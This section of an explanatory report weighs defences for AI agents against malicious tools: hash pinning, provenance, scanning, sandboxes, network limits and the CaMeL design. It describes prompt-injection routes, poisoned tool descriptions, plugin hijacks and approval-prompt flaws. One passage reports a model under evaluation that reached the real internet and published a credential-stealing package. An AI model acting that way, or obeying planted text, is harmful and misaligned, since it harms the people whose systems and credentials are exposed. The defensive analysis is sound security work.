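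## What each safeguard can and cannot establish

People who call a tool "trusted" may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ for the same tool. For example, if a hostname lapses and a stranger buys it, the address is still the approved one, but someone else now runs the server.

| Question | Safeguards that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this the code that was approved? | Version pinning |
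| Who made it? | Signatures and provenance |
| Is its behaviour harmless? | Scanning, code review and test runs |
| What could it do if it were harmful? | Permission prompts, sandboxes, network limits, short-lived credentials, and designs that separate reading from acting |

Yang and colleagues give a similar list of four conditions for using a tool safely, and argue that breaking any one of them is enough to cause harm. The tool must be the one it appears to be, its code must be intact, its authority must be limited, and it must match what the user wants done, which they call "semantic binding". A tool can meet this last condition and still cause harm. For example, postmark-mcp did what its users wanted but also copied their email.

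### Pinning a version

Pinning fixes which release of a tool an agent program may install. A version number alone is a weak pin, because in some repositories the owner can put different code under the same number. A stronger pin uses a hash, a short string computed from the code that changes if any part of the code changes:

1. A reviewer approves a particular copy of the code, $x$.
2. A program computes the hash $h = H(x)$ and stores it.
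3. At each installation, the agent program downloads some code $x'$ and installs it only if $H(x') = h$.

With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same hash. A match is therefore excellent evidence that the code is what the reviewer approved, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was right to approve it.

Pinning a tool's version has to cover its dependencies too. Molecule AI, a software project, warns in its security notes that a loose version range can let in a malicious release published after an audit. It recommends pinning exact versions, which protected users of LiteLLM's official container image.

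Pinning protects against harmful code that arrives in an update and harmful text that comes with the package, such as a skill's instruction file. It doesn't protect against harmful text in tool results or in outside pages that a skill's instructions have the agent read. It also can't keep the program on a remote server from changing, although an application could store a hash of each tool description and ask the user for approval again when one changes. That check would have detected the changed description in Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day tool.

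The main drawback of pinning is the labour it requires. A pin holds back security fixes along with malicious updates, so a user who had pinned a vulnerable version of mcp-remote would have kept the flaw until someone changed the pin. If an agent had five tools, each with 40 dependencies that released a new version every month, a reviewer would have to read about 200 releases a month to check them all.

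### Plugin4Shell

A pin works only if the agent program carries out the comparison in the third step. In September 2026 AIR, the firm behind the fake skill, reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four popular coding agents did not. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI reportedly requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Even if the marketplace had reviewed and pinned the plugin correctly, someone who controlled its repository could supply different code while the agent reported a normal installation.

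Digital Matters points out in *Plugin4Shell* (2026) that an attacker might control a repository by being its author, stealing a maintainer's account or taking over a project that changes hands. This is realistic, since AIR had earlier reported hijacks of 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents, through takeovers of the repositories behind them. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, according to Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026), so an installed plugin could change without the user doing anything.

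AIR told the four vendors in June and published its findings on 17 September. The table gives the position in late September.

| Agent program | Repair | What the vendor published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, June 2026 | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry that Digital Matters could find |
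| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the program for most users |

Most information about the vendors' positions comes through AIR. AIR reports that Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June and that Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not repair Gemini CLI. OpenAI's changelog entry is the clearest public statement from a vendor. GitHub's documentation still described pinned plugins as immune to later changes in the repository, although AIR had found that this protection was missing.

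According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the repair takes about one line of code, which compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. Digital Matters found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four vendors, so an operator who relied on advisories to decide when to update would have had no warning.

AIR, which sells a product that filters plugins, claims that millions of agents were vulnerable. That figure reflects how widely people use these programs, not how many attacks took place. However, the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support AIR's central finding.

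In November GitHub gave company administrators a setting that makes Copilot accept skills, hooks, MCP servers and other additions only through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. With this setting, a company has one channel to review instead of several. But every addition then depends on the plugin checks, so a missing check on pins would matter more.

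### Signatures and provenance

A digital signature connects a file to a key. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key, $pk$. When she releases a tool, her software computes the file's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature, $\sigma$. The user's software then computes the hash of the file it downloaded and checks that

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, H(x), \sigma) = \text{true}.$$

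If a signature check passes, someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The user still needs good reason to believe the key belongs to the publisher she has in mind, because whoever makes a lookalike can sign it with their own key.

Provenance adds evidence of how the file came to exist. A typical system works like this:

1. A build service takes the source code from a named repository at a particular version.
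2. It builds the package and computes the package's hash.
3. It signs a statement that contains the hash, the source and the build instructions.
4. The user's software checks the signature, compares the hash with the downloaded file, and confirms that the source and build service are the expected ones.

The last comparison is easy to overlook. If the software accepts a valid statement from any source, an attacker can build malicious code in his own repository and get a valid statement for it.

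A provenance check that accepted only packages from LiteLLM's own build process would have rejected the ones the attacker uploaded directly to PyPI.

A correctly signed release can pass all the checks and still be malicious, because the checks test where it came from, not what it does. The publisher may be the attacker, as with postmark-mcp. An attacker may become a maintainer, as with event-stream, and put harmful code through the genuine repository and build. The build may also be unsafe. LiteLLM's compromised scanner ran inside the project's build environment, where a program might be able to alter a package before the build service signs it.

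Like pins, signatures and provenance protect both the code and the text inside a package, but they don't cover what a tool returns later. They require little effort from users once the checks are automatic. Publishers have to protect their keys and maintain a sound build process, and a user who refuses everything unsigned loses access to many small projects.

### Scanning and test runs

A scanner looks for signs of harmful behaviour in a tool's code or text, sometimes by using a language model to read it. It can check for both malicious code and prompt injection, but Trent notes that traditional scanners often miss instructions written in ordinary prose. A scanner also can't check text that doesn't exist yet, such as future tool results or the changes AIR made to an outside page after its skill had passed the scan.

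Because malicious tools are rare, even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. Kan and colleagues' AI reviewer caught 98.3% of the readable malicious updates and flagged none of the 100 harmless versions it was tested on, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the rate were 1% and a registry scanned 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% were malicious (the share Liu and colleagues confirmed), the reviewer would catch about 157 of the 160 malicious skills and also flag about 998 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in seven would be correct, so the registry would need people to check the flagged skills, or it would reject many honest authors.

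Blocking every tool with a security flaw would be much worse. According to Trent, more than a third of the skills in Snyk's audit had at least one flaw. That is more than 17 flawed skills for each malicious payload Snyk confirmed.

Test runs give stronger evidence because the tester observes side effects directly. They take longer, miss code that activates only under conditions absent from the test, and can be dangerous to the tester. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under evaluation had reached the real internet and published a package that stole credentials, apparently believing it was still in a simulation. Trent writes that the package ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the credentials stolen from it gave access to further systems. A scanner that runs unknown code therefore needs its own sandbox and should hold no valuable credentials.

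### Limits on a harmful tool

Permission prompts help mainly with the text route, and they cost attention: most of the developers in Anthropic's test approved a dangerous command anyway.

A prompt also has to show what the user is approving. In early 2026 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in six coding assistants. In several of them, the prompt showed a harmless file name when the agent was about to edit a sensitive file. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw, Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had not released a fix, and Anthropic disputed the finding. A careful user of an affected version could have read every prompt and still unknowingly approved an edit to a sensitive file.

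**Sandboxes** protect against malicious code in a tool, provided the tool's program runs inside one. They protect less against prompt injection, because an agent that obeys planted text can misuse tools the sandbox permits. The main difficulty is set-up, since a tool stops working if the sandbox withholds a file it needs, and users may then loosen the sandbox until it protects very little. Sandboxes can also have flaws. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes several, most of which vendors have fixed.

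Network limits restrict which addresses a program can contact. They can stop malicious code from sending stolen files straight to an attacker, and stop an agent from opening an attacker's web page. They can't distinguish proper from improper use of a permitted service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of outgoing mail. If the network allows it, a planted instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible email. Someone also has to maintain the list of permitted addresses, which is easy for a calendar tool and nearly impossible for a general web browser.

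Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use what they steal. A key stolen at a random moment in its 90-day life will work for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a token that lasts an hour. This helps against the code route once someone has removed the malicious program. While the program is still running, it may steal each new token as it arrives. Short-lived credentials don't stop an agent from misusing a valid token after reading planted text. Companies also need a system that renews tokens automatically, and long tasks can fail when a token expires.

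### CaMeL and the separation of reading from acting

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, gives the choice of actions to a model that never reads untrusted text. For the meeting with Maya, this planning model would see the user's request and write a short program, roughly like this:

```
slots = search_calendar(user, maya, next_week)
time = extract(slots, "first half hour when both are free", format=datetime)
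send_email(to=maya, subject="Meeting", body=time)
```

A separate interpreter runs the program. The `extract` step calls a second model, which reads the calendar results but has no tools and can return only a date and time. If a calendar entry contains instructions to email the user's diary to a stranger, the second model might follow them, but it cannot send anything, and the recipient was already fixed before the calendar was read.

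The interpreter also records where each value came from. Before a tool call, it applies a policy that can depend on this origin, such as a rule that text from the user's documents may go only to her colleagues. *Operationalizing CaMeL* emphasises that this requires no change to the model, which CaMeL treats as a black box. It also notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that some features of that language make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow.

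Simple tracking follows the values a program copies, but it can miss data that only affects which steps the program takes. For example, a plan might email the director an invitation only if a calendar note marks the meeting as urgent. Whoever writes the note then controls whether the director gets the email, even though the email contains none of the note's text. A strict version of CaMeL also tracks this kind of influence.

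*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and other services. With no defence, planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the model's own training, so CaMeL had almost no room to improve on that measure. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence. When the attackers planted misleading data instead, 23.1% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL with normal tracking and none succeeded against the strict version. The other defences let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of these attacks.

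These results partly answer the problem of false facts, which filters for instructions miss. Strict tracking can block a payment that uses an account number from an untrusted source, although it doesn't detect whether the number is false. The same rule will interfere when the user wants to pay an invoice that arrived by email.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes earlier AgentDojo results in which CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences, with comparatively little loss of usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, tested CaMeL and another system-level design, DRIFT, with small or fast models. Across nine combinations of design and model, attacks succeeded 0.0% to 6.4% of the time, and agents completed 26.3% to 66.7% of their tasks when not under attack. Leading models would probably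 write better plans, but even the most useful combination tested failed a third of ordinary tasks, which is too many for a good assistant, however safe.

Planning ahead is even harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner can't predict which windows will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) handles this with a plan that includes branches for different situations. A second model describes the screen, and a separate check stops the task if the description seems to be the result of an attack. Without this check, a misleading screen could still make the program follow the wrong branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines another problem that arises when several agents work together, which is that text planted in one agent's database can reach another agent.

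CaMeL can't confine a tool's own code. In the notation $\mathrm{Invoke}(T, \theta, \mathcal{C}) \to (o, \Delta)$, it controls the choice of tool $T$ and the arguments $\theta$, and it restricts what the output $o$ can influence. The side effects $\Delta$ happen inside the tool's program, outside CaMeL's interpreter. An agent built on CaMeL could have called postmark-mcp with the correct recipient and an approved message, and the package would still have sent its hidden copy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* therefore presents the design as an addition to sandboxing.

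Tool descriptions are another gap in CaMeL's protection. The planner relies on a description of each tool, so if these come from the tools' suppliers, a poisoned one enters the part of the system that CaMeL is meant to protect. CaMeL's policies might still block the resulting tool call. AgentDojo's attacks arrive in the data that tools return, so good results on it don't show how CaMeL would handle a poisoned description. Operators can reduce this risk by reviewing the descriptions or writing their own, then pinning them.

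### Official advice and MCP's requirements

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies combines several of these safeguards. For third-party components, it recommends that organisations:

- keep a trusted registry of components and verify where each one came from
- allow only approved tools and versions, and check them regularly
- log each use of a tool and its result in a form that people can read
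- separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear limits on each
- restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly
- write tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language

The guidance also advises running agents in isolated environments where they can't alter the logs. It recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The agencies want components to be both approved and up to date. These aims conflict whenever a new version comes out, and the guidance leaves each organisation to decide how long its review may take.

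A list of approved packages can fail once an attacker is inside the company's systems. Trent describes an intrusion, reported by Google's Mandiant team in September 2026, in which an attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session and had it recommend a poisoned package. A strict list would probably have blocked that package. But the attacker then spread malware through about 100 internal repositories and poisoned a package under the company's own name, which many lists would allow.

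MCP's own requirements are narrower. They include the rules described earlier on one-click installation, sign-in addresses and identifiers supplied by the model. Since 2025, the specification has also required remote servers to reject access tokens issued for a different service, so that a token given to one server can't be used to access another. It only recommends sandboxing local servers and letting a person refuse tool calls. These rules prevent some serious mistakes by honest developers, but a malicious email server could follow all the rules that apply to servers and still copy every message.

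Published tests cover only part of this advice. Kan and colleagues tested reviews of new versions, and the CaMeL evaluations tested a separation much like the one between "Reader" and "Actuator". Anthropic's developer test examined human approval, with discouraging results. The guidance presents its recommendations as best practice and doesn't report how much each one reduces attacks. Approval by several agents is especially doubtful until someone tests it against compromised tools, because agents that run the same model and read the same text may all make the same mistake.

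### Three safeguards applied to the five-tool agent

The table compares how far each safeguard covers the two routes.

| Safeguard | Text route | Code route | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Fixes text inside a package, but not results | Blocks unapproved updates to local tools | Reviewing new versions, including security fixes |
| Signatures and provenance | Show who published the text in a package | Block packages from outside the expected build | Key and build management for publishers |
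| Scanning and test runs | Find some planted instructions | Find much malicious code, but miss some that is concealed | Time, and false alarms |
| Permission prompts | Let a person refuse a harmful call | Little effect once a tool is running | Attention |
| Sandboxes | Limited effect | Restrict what the program can reach | Set-up, and tools that stop working |
| Network limits | Block some destinations | Block direct transfers to an attacker | Maintaining lists of addresses |
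| Short-lived credentials | Little effect | Shorten the use of stolen credentials | Automatic renewal |
| CaMeL | Restricts what results can cause | No effect inside the tool's program | Policies to write, and some lost tasks |

The agent described earlier has a calendar reader, a document reader, web search, a file editor and a mailer. Its owner could first pin every local program and its dependencies. If the mailer's publisher then releases a version that copies messages, the agent keeps the old one until she approves the change. Pinning does not affect web search results, so planted text in a result can still lead the agent to email her documents to a stranger.

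She then adds network limits. The calendar reader, document reader and file editor get no network access, web search can contact only the search company, and the mailer can contact only her mail provider. Malicious code in the document reader can no longer send data out directly. The text attack still works, because the stolen documents would leave through the mail provider as an ordinary message.

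Finally, the owner rebuilds the agent on CaMeL and asks it to arrange the meeting. The plan uses only the calendar reader and the mailer, with Maya as the fixed recipient. Planted text could previously reach everything in $A_1 \cup \cdots \cup A_5$, but now it can at most change the time in one email to Maya. The planner also no longer processes untrusted input, which is property A in the Rule of Two. The owner loses the convenience of telling the agent to read Maya's reply and do whatever it asks. She is also still exposed if the mailer was malicious when she first approved it. The mailer has to receive the invitation to send it, and it can send a copy to someone else through the same mail provider unless the provider restricts the recipients.
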